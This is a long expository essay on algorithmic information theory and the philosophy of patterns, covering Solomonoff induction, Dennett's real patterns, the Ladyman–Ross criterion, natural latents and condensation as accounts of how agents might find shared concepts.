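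Goodman's own answer was that people have used "green" in far more past predictions than "grue", so the preference for "green" depends on how people have described things rather than on a fact about emeralds.

### Shared knowledge as a common language

People who communicate share a lot of background knowledge, which suggests measuring complexity relative to that knowledge. The *conditional complexity* K(x|z) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given z as input, not counting the length of z. If z is a physics textbook, the laws of gravity add almost nothing to the length of the astronomer's description, just as if they were built into the language.

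Conditioning on z can also shrink the constant. Suppose z contains translators between two languages. A program in either language can then refer to the translator in z instead of including it, so the two conditional complexities differ by at most the length of that reference, which might be a few dozen bits instead of 10,000. Observers who share a large background z can therefore agree closely, relative to z, on what else is structure, but an observer with a different background can still separate structure from noise differently. The length of the reference also depends on the languages, though only a strange language would make it long.

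Shared knowledge can reveal structure as well as remove it. An encrypted message looks like noise to someone without the key, but someone with the key finds the regularities of ordinary prose in it.

In *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, Bédard examines how auxiliary information z changes the amount of structure. The relativity in the title is to z, not to the choice of universal computer. Bédard shows that, without z, sophistication and converted depth both amount to the number of binary digits of the *halting probability*, the chance that a randomly chosen program halts, that one would know by the time a program finishes.

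Sophistication follows a clock for programs that can consult z, while converted depth follows the original clock. The two clocks differ only if z contains halting information, which may be useless without a hint. For example, a string made of digits 501 to 2,000 of the halting probability doesn't help decide which programs halt without the first 500 digits, but with them all 1,500 of its digits become useful.

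Bédard illustrates the gap with a string whose shortest two-part code stays as long as possible until the model part describes the whole string. Suppose the string has a million bits and a complexity of 600,000, and is cut into halves x and y. Each half looks like 500,000 coin tosses and has a sophistication near 0. Milovanov proved that any 600,000 bits of the full string, plus a very short hint, are enough to recover the rest. Someone who has x therefore needs only about 100,000 more bits to describe y, all of them structure. The converted depth of y given x is 600,000.

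So y is pure noise to one observer and pure structure to another, although both use the same universal computer. Nobody will meet this string in practice, but the same thing happens with the encrypted message, which is ordinary data. Bédard also gives a formula for the sophistication of a pair (x, y). It is the larger of the sophistication of x and the number of digits of the halting probability that one can compute from x together with the structure of y given x. Here that is 600,000, the sophistication of the whole string.

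### Does a short description deserve belief?

Supporters of the theory often claim that it justifies *Occam's razor*, the rule that one should prefer simple explanations. Their main evidence is Solomonoff's method of prediction, which gives every program that reproduces the data so far a weight of 2^(−length) and predicts the next symbol from the combined weight of the programs that print it. If any computable process generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. Because the method favours short programs, this convergence seems to show that favouring them leads to the truth.

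Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal prediction*, argues that this justification fails and that equating simplicity with compressibility is itself problematic. His objection is clearest if we treat Solomonoff's method as a Bayesian mixture, in which every hypothesis has a prior weight. If the true hypothesis has weight w, the mixture loses at most log 1/w bits in total compared with someone who knew the truth from the start. With a weight of 2^(−20), it loses at most 20 bits, however simple or complex the hypothesis is. Convergence requires only that the true hypothesis has some weight. On Sterkenburg's analysis, the method assumes that a computer could in some sense carry out the process behind the data, which is an assumption about the world rather than a preference for simplicity.

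Grünwald and Vitányi reply that nobody can give infinitely many hypotheses equal weight, so all but a few must have long descriptions. They also point out that MDL is guaranteed to eventually find a true model among its candidates only if complexity is measured by the lengths of an actual code. With a measure that no code could achieve, MDL can go on choosing overly complex hypotheses forever. They add that preferring simple models is wise on small samples even when a very complex process generated the data. These are good reasons to use *some* code, but almost any code would do, and they don't show that hypotheses that happen to be short in LISP are more likely to be true.

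Solomonoff's method has another problem, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A universal predictor should be computable and should learn every computable pattern, but Putnam showed that no method can meet both requirements. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor to find which of two symbols it rates more likely to come next, and then prints the other. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct symbol more than an even chance. Solomonoff's method is computable only in a weaker sense, and Sterkenburg shows that a generalised version of Putnam's argument still applies to it. He also doubts that the method is a useful ideal for machine learning.

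Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the standard replies to two objections conflict. The first objection is that the weights depend on the choice of universal computer. Defenders reply that different choices converge as data accumulate. If two computers differ by a constant C, neither method loses more than about C bits to the other, however long the sequence. The second objection is that the weights are uncomputable, and defenders reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that the replies conflict because these approximations don't always converge with one another.

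Putnam's construction shows how this can happen. It takes any computable predictor A and builds a sequence on which A keeps failing. A second computable predictor, B, might include that sequence among its hypotheses and soon predict it almost perfectly. Their predictions then disagree forever.

In practical compression, the choice of language can matter permanently. A defender could reply that nobody will meet such a sequence by accident, and that two approximations do converge on any source to which both give some weight. For example, two statisticians who both allow for biased coins will eventually agree about a coin, whatever codes they use. But this agreement comes from the overlap between their model classes, not from the invariance theorem, which doesn't cover methods that can't run every program.

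## Are compressible patterns real independently of the observer?

If a change of language can make "grue" simpler than "green", description length alone can't show that greenness is a real feature of emeralds. Many philosophers have nevertheless used compression to decide which patterns are real. Calling a pattern independent of the observer can mean that it exists no matter who looks, that every observer ought to prefer it to other patterns, or that every observer would eventually find it. Compression gives good reason to think that large patterns exist no matter who looks. It gives observers reason to prefer the same patterns only if they have the same aims, and it gives almost no reason to expect that everyone will find the same patterns.

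### Dennett's bar code

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether beliefs are real. People predict each other's behaviour very successfully by attributing beliefs, but it is unclear whether anything in the brain corresponds to a single belief. Dennett argued that beliefs are real enough if talk of them describes a real pattern in what people do, and he used a simpler example to explain what makes a pattern real.

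In Dennett's example, a program printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so each frame had five black bars. The program also added random noise, more to some frames than to others. A frame's *bit map* gives the colour of each dot and takes 900 bits. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in the data if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

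An almost clean frame can be described briefly by mentioning the bars and listing the few exceptions. Two of the frames had 25% noise, so about 225 dots had the wrong colour. Listing these one by one would take about 10 bits each, which in total is far more than the bit map. But stating how many there are, and then giving the set's position in a list of all sets of that size, takes only about 735 bits. The bars are therefore still a real pattern in those frames. In the noisiest frame, no description that mentions the bars is shorter than the bit map. Dennett therefore denies that the bars are there, even though the same program printed them, because his criterion concerns the data and not where they came from.

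Dennett points out that a noisy frame would look random to us in hexadecimal, because each digit stands for four dots and the bars are ten dots wide. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that were there "all along, but just invisible to us".

### The choice of encoding

Someone could cheat by naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter. Dennett replies that a system of names has to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, so the names take 900 bits too. But Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, shows that this requirement doesn't prevent cheating, because a universal computer contrived like Müller's can describe every frame and still compress one chosen frame to a single bit. Any finite data therefore contain a pattern in some language.

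Petersen is tempted to say that small universal computers are more natural than contrived ones, but this reply faces the same difficulties as the search for a natural language. He also compares compressibility to velocity, which depends on a frame of reference that anyone can state. This comparison is too generous to compressibility, because a formula converts velocities exactly from one frame to another, whereas the invariance theorem only limits how far two description lengths can differ. His comparison with "visible" is better, because whether something is visible depends on the kind of eye but not on anybody's opinion.

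By the invariance theorem, large patterns remain patterns when the language changes. If data compress by more than C bits in one language, they also compress in any language where a C-bit program can translate from the first. One of Petersen's pictures uses 128 shades of grey, which take 7 bits per pixel, but contains a blob that uses only 32 shades, which take 5. A blob of 10,000 pixels saves nearly 20,000 bits, so it still compresses after adding a 10,000-bit translator. A blob of 1,000 pixels saves at most 2,000 bits, so it might not be a pattern in the other language. Cats and tables contain so much repetition that they should count as patterns in any language people are likely to use.

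Patterns also depend on the choice of data. Anyone can create a pattern by writing a random string twice and calling the result a data set. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez reply that only genuine data from empirical research should count, but they leave open what makes data genuine. Researchers choose what to measure, so even a large pattern exists for all observers only relative to a particular set of measurements.

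### Are there too many patterns?

James McAllister, who earlier rejected effective complexity because a data set contains several patterns, argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) that all patterns are real. McAllister uses measurements of sea level as an example. The surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity is uneven, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, for reasons that include tides and currents. Someone who studies the Earth's rotation treats the smaller differences as noise, although they have causes too.

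McAllister counts as a pattern anything that can be subtracted from the data to leave a remainder, so any string of the right length qualifies. Since the world causes the whole data set, he concludes that something in the world must cause each of these patterns. This doesn't follow, because a height of 5 metres equals 100 metres minus 95, yet nothing need have caused the 100. Requiring patterns to compress the data also excludes nearly all of them. If the "pattern" in a 1,000-bit record is an unrelated random string, the string and the remainder each take about 1,000 bits to describe, which together is twice the length of the record itself.

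McAllister has a stronger argument against compression as a test. Suppose a real cause leaves a pattern in an experiment's results, and this pattern compresses them best. By changing the other influences on the experiment, we could make a bogus pattern compress the new results better. That is true, but our arrangement would then cause the bogus pattern. Chance would rarely produce one, since fewer than one string in a million compresses by 20 bits or more in any given language. So compression is good evidence that a pattern has some cause, but it doesn't identify the cause.

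Tyler Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021) argues that the way data scientists use models undermines the usual justification for Dennett's criterion. His *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes testing how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is well realised, a short program can do the interpreting. One could claim that passing clouds are playing chess by matching each cloud to a move, but the table of matches would be about as long as the record of the game. For a chess computer, a short rule is enough to read the moves from its memory. This test excludes many fanciful patterns, but a program's length still depends on the language it is written in.

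*Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (Wheeler, 2019) discusses the theory that the laws of nature are the algorithms in the best compression of all empirical data. Wheeler objects that the universe as a whole appears to be incompressible. This can't be strictly true if any part of the data compresses substantially, because one could compress that part and copy out the rest. But most of the data may still be noise, and the best compression could contain a great deal that nobody would call a law.

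### The Ladyman–Ross criterion

In their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross applied Dennett's idea to everything that exists. Ladyman summarised their view in the Mindscape interview *James Ladyman on Reality, Metaphysics, and Complexity* as "to be is to be a real pattern". He and Ross tightened Dennett's criterion in two ways.

A real pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that it supports calculations about unobserved cases. An equation for planetary motion, for instance, gives positions that astronomers haven't yet measured. The pattern must also be non-redundant, so that a complete description of the world would lose something without it. In the full definition, a model of the pattern must carry information about some pattern P in an encoding with less logical depth than P's bit map, and no physically possible device may be able to project P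 from another real pattern of lower logical depth than the candidate pattern.

McAllister objects that the criterion, by referring to physically possible devices, relies on current physics to decide what is real, even though it is supposed to explain physics, among other things. Ladyman and Ross would probably accept this, since they want to judge projectibility by the best current science.

Suñé and Martínez show that the definition of a real pattern can let in unrelated noise. They replace logical depth with Kolmogorov complexity in it, so that a pattern is real if it carries information about some data D and no simpler pattern is enough to reconstruct all of D. Suppose D is a random 600-megabyte string A written twice, and A₁ is the first 200 megabytes of A. A₁ is a real pattern because knowing it saves 200 megabytes in describing D. If we add 200 megabytes of unrelated noise to A₁, the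 padded string saves just as much. Nothing shorter than 600 megabytes can reconstruct D, so the padded string also counts as real.

To fix this, they call a pattern Q *dispensable* for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

A pattern Q is dispensable for a data set D if some simpler pattern P exists and Q adds nothing to P in describing D. The padded string is dispensable because A₁ is simpler and just as informative. A real pattern is one that carries information about at least one data set and isn't dispensable for it.

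The new definition removes the padding, but it still counts A, A₁ and every other long stretch of A as real. Suñé and Martínez welcome this, since a geneticist who finds one repeated stretch of DNA has discovered something, even if a longer stretch repeats too. For the same reason, they don't use the model part of the best two-part code, which contains all the regularities at once, whereas scientists usually study them one at a time.

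Petersen's stricter rule is that things make up a further thing only if the best compression of the whole scene refers to them as a unit. Half of a lump of clay is not an object, because describing it separately from the other half would take extra bits. The clay and the table under it don't form an object either, because neither helps to describe the other. The shortest description of D stores A once and prints it twice, so A is a unit and A₁ isn't. The two proposals disagree about A₁ because Suñé and Martínez want to count partial discoveries while Petersen wants an inventory of objects, and compression doesn't determine which aim to adopt.

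Petersen's rule also has the odd result that two similar coins form a further object when they touch, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen found incredible. Biological species are perhaps a better case, since knowing an animal's species shortens the description of almost everything else about it. *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (Millhouse, Petersen and Ross, 2026) extends the debate to species and other subjects.

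### Should everyone prefer the same pattern?

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones bets on a pattern of bars and accepts many errors. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones calls noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real, but Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with much less work. Dennett thinks the choice between the patterns should depend on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation one can do.

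If Jones and Brown both wanted the shortest complete description, one pattern would often be the right choice. Suppose Jones is wrong 25% of the time. For 900 dots, the data part of his description takes about 730 bits and Brown's takes about 258, so Brown's pattern is better if it takes less than about 470 extra bits to describe. The saving grows with the data, so Brown's pattern must give the shorter description once the series is long enough. Jones's preference is reasonable only because he cares about effort as well as length.

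Dennett thinks some disagreements could be permanent. Brown and Jones might interpret the beliefs of a woman called Ella differently, agreeing on most of her behaviour but not on whether she will kill herself. Each interpretation could be reliable in the long run, with its failures treated as noise. Dennett concludes that both patterns would be equally real and that the choice between them would be "up to the observer".

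But compression favours using both interpretations. Suppose each answers 80% of yes-or-no questions about Ella correctly, and their errors are independent. With either one alone, each answer takes about 0.72 bits to describe. When the two agree, they are right 94% of the time, and when they disagree, we have to guess, so using both reduces the average to about 0.54 bits. For a long record, the shortest description would therefore include both. This supports Dennett's claim that both are real, but it doesn't establish what Ella believes, since the combination isn't a consistent set of beliefs.

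A note in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* says that Crutchfield's methods build the smallest model with all the available predictive power, although nobody had yet proved that this model was unique. The causal states are now known to be unique in this sense. Observers who want all the predictive information in the same data should therefore agree on the model, but Jones and Brown both accept errors to make their work easier.

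### Would everyone find the same patterns?

Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game at a glance, but do much worse with randomly placed pieces. Novices find both equally hard. Dennett uses this to show that noticing patterns can depend on knowledge as well as on the senses. Petersen adds that, even with perfect access to the data, finding a good compression can take unreasonably long, so observers can be wrong about what is compressible even for them.

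By Dennett's criterion, the output of a pseudorandom generator contains a pattern, but no observer limited to polynomial time can detect it. Dennett also holds that a pattern is by definition something an observer could in principle recognise. The criterion and this definition are consistent only if "in principle" allows unlimited computing time.

Observers with limited time may also need patterns that others can do without, such as the gliders in the Game of Life. Dennett describes an enormous configuration in that game that plays chess. Someone who knows this can predict its next move by thinking about chess instead of calculating the state of trillions of cells. But a catalogue of gliders and their collisions is dispensable, in Suñé and Martínez's sense, for describing the complete record of the Game of Life, because the game's rule is simpler and the catalogue follows from it. Patterns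 like these save computing time more than bits. They may be easier to count as real under Ladyman and Ross's original definition, which refers to physically possible devices and logical depth, than under the simplified version.

Petersen expects members of one species to find much the same ordinary objects, since their brains are alike and the objects are hugely compressible. He adds that evolution should favour brains that can compress whatever affects survival. This is plausible, but it explains the agreement by shared biology and needs. To explain it by compression alone, we would need theorems showing that any two good compressors must arrive at the same concepts.

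## Can two agents find the same concepts by compressing?

Suppose two agents each find a shortest program for the same data x. The agents agree in one sense, because a short program can convert either agent's program into the other's. It runs the program it is given to obtain x, then runs all programs of that length in parallel until the other agent's program outputs x. Specifying where to stop takes only about log K(x) bits, because a string has few shortest programs. But this result applies to whole programs, and a concept is only part of a description. The result doesn't imply that either program has a separate part for a concept such as "dog", let alone that both have the same one.

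Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, warns that a shortest program may be "an incomprehensible mess" instead of a beautiful theory, because brevity is the only criterion. Weather records show how this can happen. If half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the codes 0, 10 and 11 are optimal, and each day has its own digits. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, each day contains about 1.58 bits, which is not a whole number of binary digits. The shortest code then has to merge many days into one long number, so no digit belongs to any particular day.

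Two theories add conditions meant to force a description into meaningful parts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for one summary of what several objects share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published the same year, sorts information into many pieces. Each theory has a theorem about when two agents must find the same parts, but it applies only to data with the right structure.

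### What several objects share

A *latent* is a variable that an agent introduces to explain what it observes. It satisfies *mediation* if the observed objects are independent once we know its value, and *redundancy* if each object alone determines it. A *natural latent* satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as an example. We can find the temperature from any sizeable piece of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one piece by observing those in a distant piece.

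Their version for strings replaces probabilities with description lengths. A string Λ satisfies mediation if Λ, together with a remainder for each object, is a near-shortest description of all the objects jointly. It satisfies redundancy if, for every object, Λ together with that object's remainder is a near-shortest description of that object alone.

Suppose ten strings all begin with the same 5,000 random bits, and each ends with 1,000 random bits of its own. The shortest description of all ten takes about 15,000 bits, and the shortest description of one takes about 6,000.

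| Choice of Λ | Bits to describe all ten strings | Bits to describe one string |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the ten strings | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| The shared 5,000 bits | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| Nothing | 60,000 | 6,000 |

Setting Λ to the shared bits is the only choice that does as well as possible in both columns. Putting everything into Λ satisfies mediation but not redundancy, and leaving Λ empty satisfies redundancy but not mediation.

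The theorem compares two strings. If Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is all the objects together. In other words, Λ contains nearly everything in Λ′. If two agents both find natural latents, the theorem applies in both directions, so a short program can compute either latent from the other.

The proof needs only two of the objects, x₁ and x₂. By redundancy, Λ′ and a remainder form a near-shortest program for x₁. Since x₁ has few such programs, it nearly determines Λ′, and by the same argument so does x₂. By mediation, x₁ and x₂ share almost no information beyond what is in Λ. They would share any part of Λ′ missing from Λ, so that part must be small.

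For the ten strings, log K(x) is about 14, so the agents agree on the 5,000 shared bits up to some multiple of 14, which the theorem doesn't specify. This error can be large enough to hide a concept that takes only a few bits, such as the bias of a coin.

The probabilistic version has no logarithmic term, so it works for small latents. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority in one batch, meaning the side that came up more often, is nearly redundant because the batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is close to ½. Given one batch, the majority in the other has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. However, the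 majority is not a natural latent, because the batches share about 3.9 bits of information and the majority accounts for less than 1 of them.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents guarantee translation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he chooses. Bob could choose the first observation as his latent, which satisfies mediation because once the first observation is known, the second adds no information about it. By the same reasoning, he could choose the second. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

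### An order at a bar

A customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a drawing on the menu to check, the customer agrees, and the customer gets the drink they expected. Neither of them learned the category from thousands of labelled examples. If the bartender sorted drinks by strength and the customer sorted them by colour, the customer might ask for a blue drink and get an equally strong pink one.

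To explain their success, suppose that both are ideal compressors who have seen the same glasses, and treat the contents of each glass as a string. If the bar serves only one kind of drink, both look for a natural latent over the glasses, and the theorem implies that they find nearly the same one. The bartender makes a new drink by combining his latent with fresh random detail. The customer's latent contains the same information, so she can use it to describe the new drink almost as briefly as possible, and she recognises the drink as another of the same kind.

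With several kinds of drink, the customer and the bartender also have to agree on how to group the glasses. Suppose glasses 1, 2, 5 and 7 have one natural latent, 3 and 4 have another, and 6 and 8 have a third, and that glasses from different groups share no information, so describing them together saves no bits. Only one grouping is then possible, because two glasses belong together exactly when they share information. When the customer points at glass 7, the bartender knows which latent she means.

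Real drinks all have a lot in common, such as being liquids in glasses, so no two groups of drinks would be independent. Measuring complexity relative to background knowledge about drinks in general avoids this problem, but the customer and the bartender must then have already coordinated on the same background knowledge. Natural latents might organise this background knowledge too, which would let them coordinate on it, but nobody has shown this.

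Overlapping categories cause a different problem. A gin and tonic shares gin with a martini and tonic with a vodka and tonic, so all three belong to one group. But a martini shares much less with a vodka and tonic, so no single latent covers the group.

The explanation also assumes that both people divide the scene into the same individual drinks, which is a large part of what a theory of concepts should explain. It further assumes that they use the same universal computer. Otherwise, we would have to add the length of the translator between their computers to ε and ε′. With a translator of 10,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee nothing about the 5,000 bits that the ten strings share.

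Critics have pointed out that the theorem doesn't show that natural latents exist for interesting strings. One suggestion is to run a long program on many random inputs and treat the program as the latent of its outputs. This works if every output reveals nearly the whole program. But if the program is a book of a thousand cocktail recipes and each input selects one, a single drink reveals only one recipe, so the book isn't redundant. Another criticism is that people's categories also depend on what they care about, which a description of the glasses alone leaves out.

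### Shared information that neither object reveals

Two objects can share a lot of information and still have no natural latent. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) begins with a case where a natural latent does exist. If one string is the first 2,000 of 3,000 random bits and another is the last 2,000, they share the middle 1,000 bits, which anyone can copy out of either string.

Another example comes from geometry over a finite field, a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Suppose the field has 2^1000 numbers. A point (u, v) consists of two of them, so a random point takes 2,000 bits to describe. A line v = au + b is given by two numbers, a and b, so a random line also takes 2,000 bits. For a random point on a random line, someone who has the line needs only u, another 1,000 bits, to find the point, so the pair takes 3,000 bits. All three lengths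 are the same as for the overlapping strings, and the point and the line again share 1,000 bits. But no string that short programs can compute from the point alone and from the line alone contains those bits.

If there were such a string of 1,000 bits, its possible values would sort the 2^2000 points into classes of about 2^1000 each, and would sort the lines the same way. A point and a line through it would almost always belong to matching classes. There are 2^3000 such pairs, so two matching classes would have to contain about 2^2000 of them, which means nearly every point in one would lie on nearly every line in the other. But two points have only one line in common, so 2^1000 points and 2^1000 lines can form at most about 2^1500 such pairs.

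The same argument rules out even a 50-bit string. Its classes would need about 2^2950 pairs but could contain only about 2^2925.

Two related sources can share information that two people, each seeing only one source, cannot both extract. Peter Gács and János Körner discovered this in Shannon's theory, and Andrei Muchnik later found it for individual strings. Gács and Körner defined *common information* as the amount of randomness that both people can extract, which can't exceed the mutual information of the sources. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) gives a new proof of their condition for the two quantities to be equal. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, they are equal exactly when an exact natural latent exists. According to *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings* (2025), Muchnik observed that the information a point and a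 line share is hard to "materialize".

Ordinary noise can also make shared information impossible to extract. *Common information revisited* (Razenshteyn, 2011) studies pairs of strings in which one is a copy of the other with a fixed fraction of the bits flipped. With 10% of the bits flipped in a long random string, the two strings share about 0.53 bits per symbol, but short programs can extract almost none of this from each. Razenshteyn asks how long three messages a, b and c must be if a and c are enough to rebuild one string, and b and c the other. The common message c can contain the shared information only if it also contains a lot of information that at least one of the strings lacks.

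Two people's views of the same scene are more like noisy copies than overlapping strings. A fact can be recovered despite the noise if each view repeats it many times. For example, every patch of a red bicycle's frame in a photograph shows that the frame is red. Natural latents are therefore more likely to capture large, repetitive features than fine detail.

These failures also occur in ordinary strings, unlike the effects that depend on the halting problem. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017) shows that strings with very simple good models can have the worst possible extractability. Communication can help. If the agent with the point sends u, the agent with the line can calculate v, and both then know a 1,000-bit number that the message didn't reveal. But the message is also 1,000 bits long, and the paper shows that for some pairs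 a short exchange is not enough to agree on a long common secret.

### Notebooks at an information desk

Demski explains condensation by imagining an information desk whose clerks keep answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the total length of the fetched notebooks short. Repeating a fact in two notebooks is wasteful when a visitor needs both notebooks, and putting unrelated facts in one notebook is wasteful when a visitor needs only one of the facts.

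In Eisenstat's version, the answers are random variables, which he calls *given variables*, and the notebooks are latents. The latents that contribute to a given variable must be enough to reconstruct it. The score for a group of given variables is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to at least one of them. Each latent's entropy is conditional on the more widely applicable latents above it, because the clerk will have fetched those too. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the group, and a condensation is *perfect* if it reaches this minimum for every group.

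Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A fair coin selects a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The three words contain 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word.

| Arrangement | Question about word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
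|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A separate notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged with all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic tagged only with words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the last two arrangements each word also has its own notebook. If word 1 can't use the topic notebook, its own notebook has to repeat the topic. Using one notebook for everything takes 4 bits in total, and so does using one for the topic and one for each word, so compression gives no reason to choose between them. Condensation favors the separate topic notebook because the shorter questions then take fewer bits to answer. Demski compares compression to making something denser and condensation to forming separate droplets.

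A larger example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters. The clusters form two groups of neighbours, and all of them have one of three possible shapes. A model that generates the points in order, each from all the points before it, has a perfect score for the full set of 36. But to answer a question about only the last point, it has to retrieve information about all the others. A model that generates the whole picture from one list of numbers, as many neural networks do, also scores well only for the full set.

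A better arrangement has one latent for the common shape, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster and one for each point's remaining detail. Its score is close to the minimum for most sets of points, but not exactly at it, because a few points reveal the centre of their cluster only roughly, while the clerk has to fetch the exact centre. The excess over the minimum is the information in the latents that those points don't determine.

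A perfect condensation therefore requires every latent to be a function of any single variable it contributes to. Latents must also be independent of one another given the latents above them. These conditions resemble redundancy and mediation, but they apply to a whole system of latents at once.

Some data have no perfect condensation. Ruthenis gives the example of two random bits and a third that records whether they differ. Any two of these bits are independent, so in a perfect condensation no latent could contribute to more than one of them. All three would then need 3 bits of latents, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits. Demski traces the problem to *interaction information*, which measures what three variables have in common and can be negative.

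### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat proves that if two agents have perfect condensations of the same given variables, their concepts correspond. For any set of tags, the collection of one agent's notebooks that have at least those tags determines the other agent's collection, and vice versa.

Individual notebooks can still differ. Suppose for word 1 Alice writes 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw", while Bob writes 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Alice's bit alone doesn't help predict Bob's, but her bit and the topic together determine it. They agree about the topic and the word, but they share no concept that groups "cat" with "hammer". This seems right, because the choice of which words get a 0 is arbitrary.

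When the condensations aren't perfect, information can leak from one notebook into its neighbours. Eisenstat's approximate theorem therefore uses a slightly larger set of one agent's notebooks to recover the other agent's concept. The error bound grows with the amount of information shared by notebooks that should be independent.

*Research directions in condensation*, a research agenda from 2026, describes a looser condition called *almost perfect condensation*. In its main example, each observation is the sum of two dice rolls, and the dice have different unknown biases. One sum reveals little about a die's bias, but many sums involving that die reveal a lot. If no two dice contribute to nearly the same observations, the latents in any two good condensations should match one to one. Otherwise, each of one agent's latents should be determined by a few of the other's. The agenda states these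 results without full proofs and calls for less artificial examples.

Two agents' concepts can't always be matched one to one. Suppose someone takes 1,000 random steps to the left or right. Alice might summarise the walk by its position after step 500, then after steps 250 and 750, and so on. Bob might start with step 480 and choose different steps from Alice at every later stage. Both summaries describe the walk well, but they may have none of their main steps in common. Alice can estimate the position at each of Bob's steps from a few of her own positions, so they can translate between their descriptions without having the same concepts. How far this extends to more realistic models from physics is an open question in the agenda.

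### Turning one structure into the other

Results from 2026 show that a natural latent can be turned into a condensation, and vice versa. Turning a natural latent into a condensation involves tagging the latent with every object and giving each object its own notebook. The error in the condensation's scores is at most about the sum of the mediation and redundancy errors. In the three-word example, the topic is an exact natural latent, and this construction gives a perfect condensation.

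In the other direction, one can take any group of objects in an approximate condensation and pool every latent that contributes to more than one of them. The pool satisfies mediation but only a weaker form of redundancy, in which it can be recovered from the objects when any one of them is left out. It is a full natural latent if nearly all the information the objects share is in latents that contribute to all of them.

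For the 36 points, the pool for the complete set includes the centres of all four clusters, so one point can't determine it. Points from a single cluster come closer to having a natural latent, because they share a centre. The main advantage of condensation is that it can compare a whole hierarchy of summaries, whereas the natural latent theorem compares one at a time. When there is only one shared latent, the exact agreement theorem for condensations reduces to the one for natural latents.

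Given a random line and a point on it, any latent that the line and the point each determine on their own contains almost no information. The pair therefore has no perfect condensation and no useful natural latent.

### Condensing strings

Eisenstat's paper uses probabilities, and applying its theory to single strings instead causes a problem. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Jeremy Gillen uses a main program that can look up other strings in a list. The score for a group of observations is the total length of the strings left after deleting as many as possible while the program still prints those observations correctly. For a picture of two red squares, the list might contain one string that describes red squares in general and one string for the details of each square. All three are useful for describing the two squares together.

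But if 70% of the bits in a random record are ones, the method can't use this fact to save space, because each bit needs its own string, which must be at least one bit long. For the same reason, it couldn't use the count of ones in the coin record. Combining bits into blocks makes savings possible, but a question about one bit then requires a whole block. Gillen reports that Eisenstat has an unpublished solution, in which the main string assigns a probability p to each of the others, and each adds log 1/p bits to the score, which can be less than one bit.

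### Limits and first experiments

Condensation takes the questions as given, and Demski prefers to interpret them as questions that interest someone. On that reading, the theorem implies that two agents who want answers to the same questions will organise those answers similarly if both do it well enough, but it doesn't explain why they have the same questions.

The clerk's rules are also somewhat artificial. One could treat "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" as a single question with its own compressed answer. If every combination of questions had its own answer, the clerk would read as little as possible each time, and no notebook would contain anything shared. Demski suggests counting storage too, which would penalize repetition. He also notes that condensation ignores computing time, so the clerk may take arbitrarily long to work out an answer from the notebooks.

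Kirchner tested the score on small neural networks. On artificial data with seven known concepts arranged in a tree, sparse autoencoders achieved 86% of the possible improvement over storing every item separately, much more than random features did. The score was best when each feature was active 15% of the time, the rate at which the concepts occurred. On the opening words of children's stories, sparse autoencoders again beat *principal component analysis*, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

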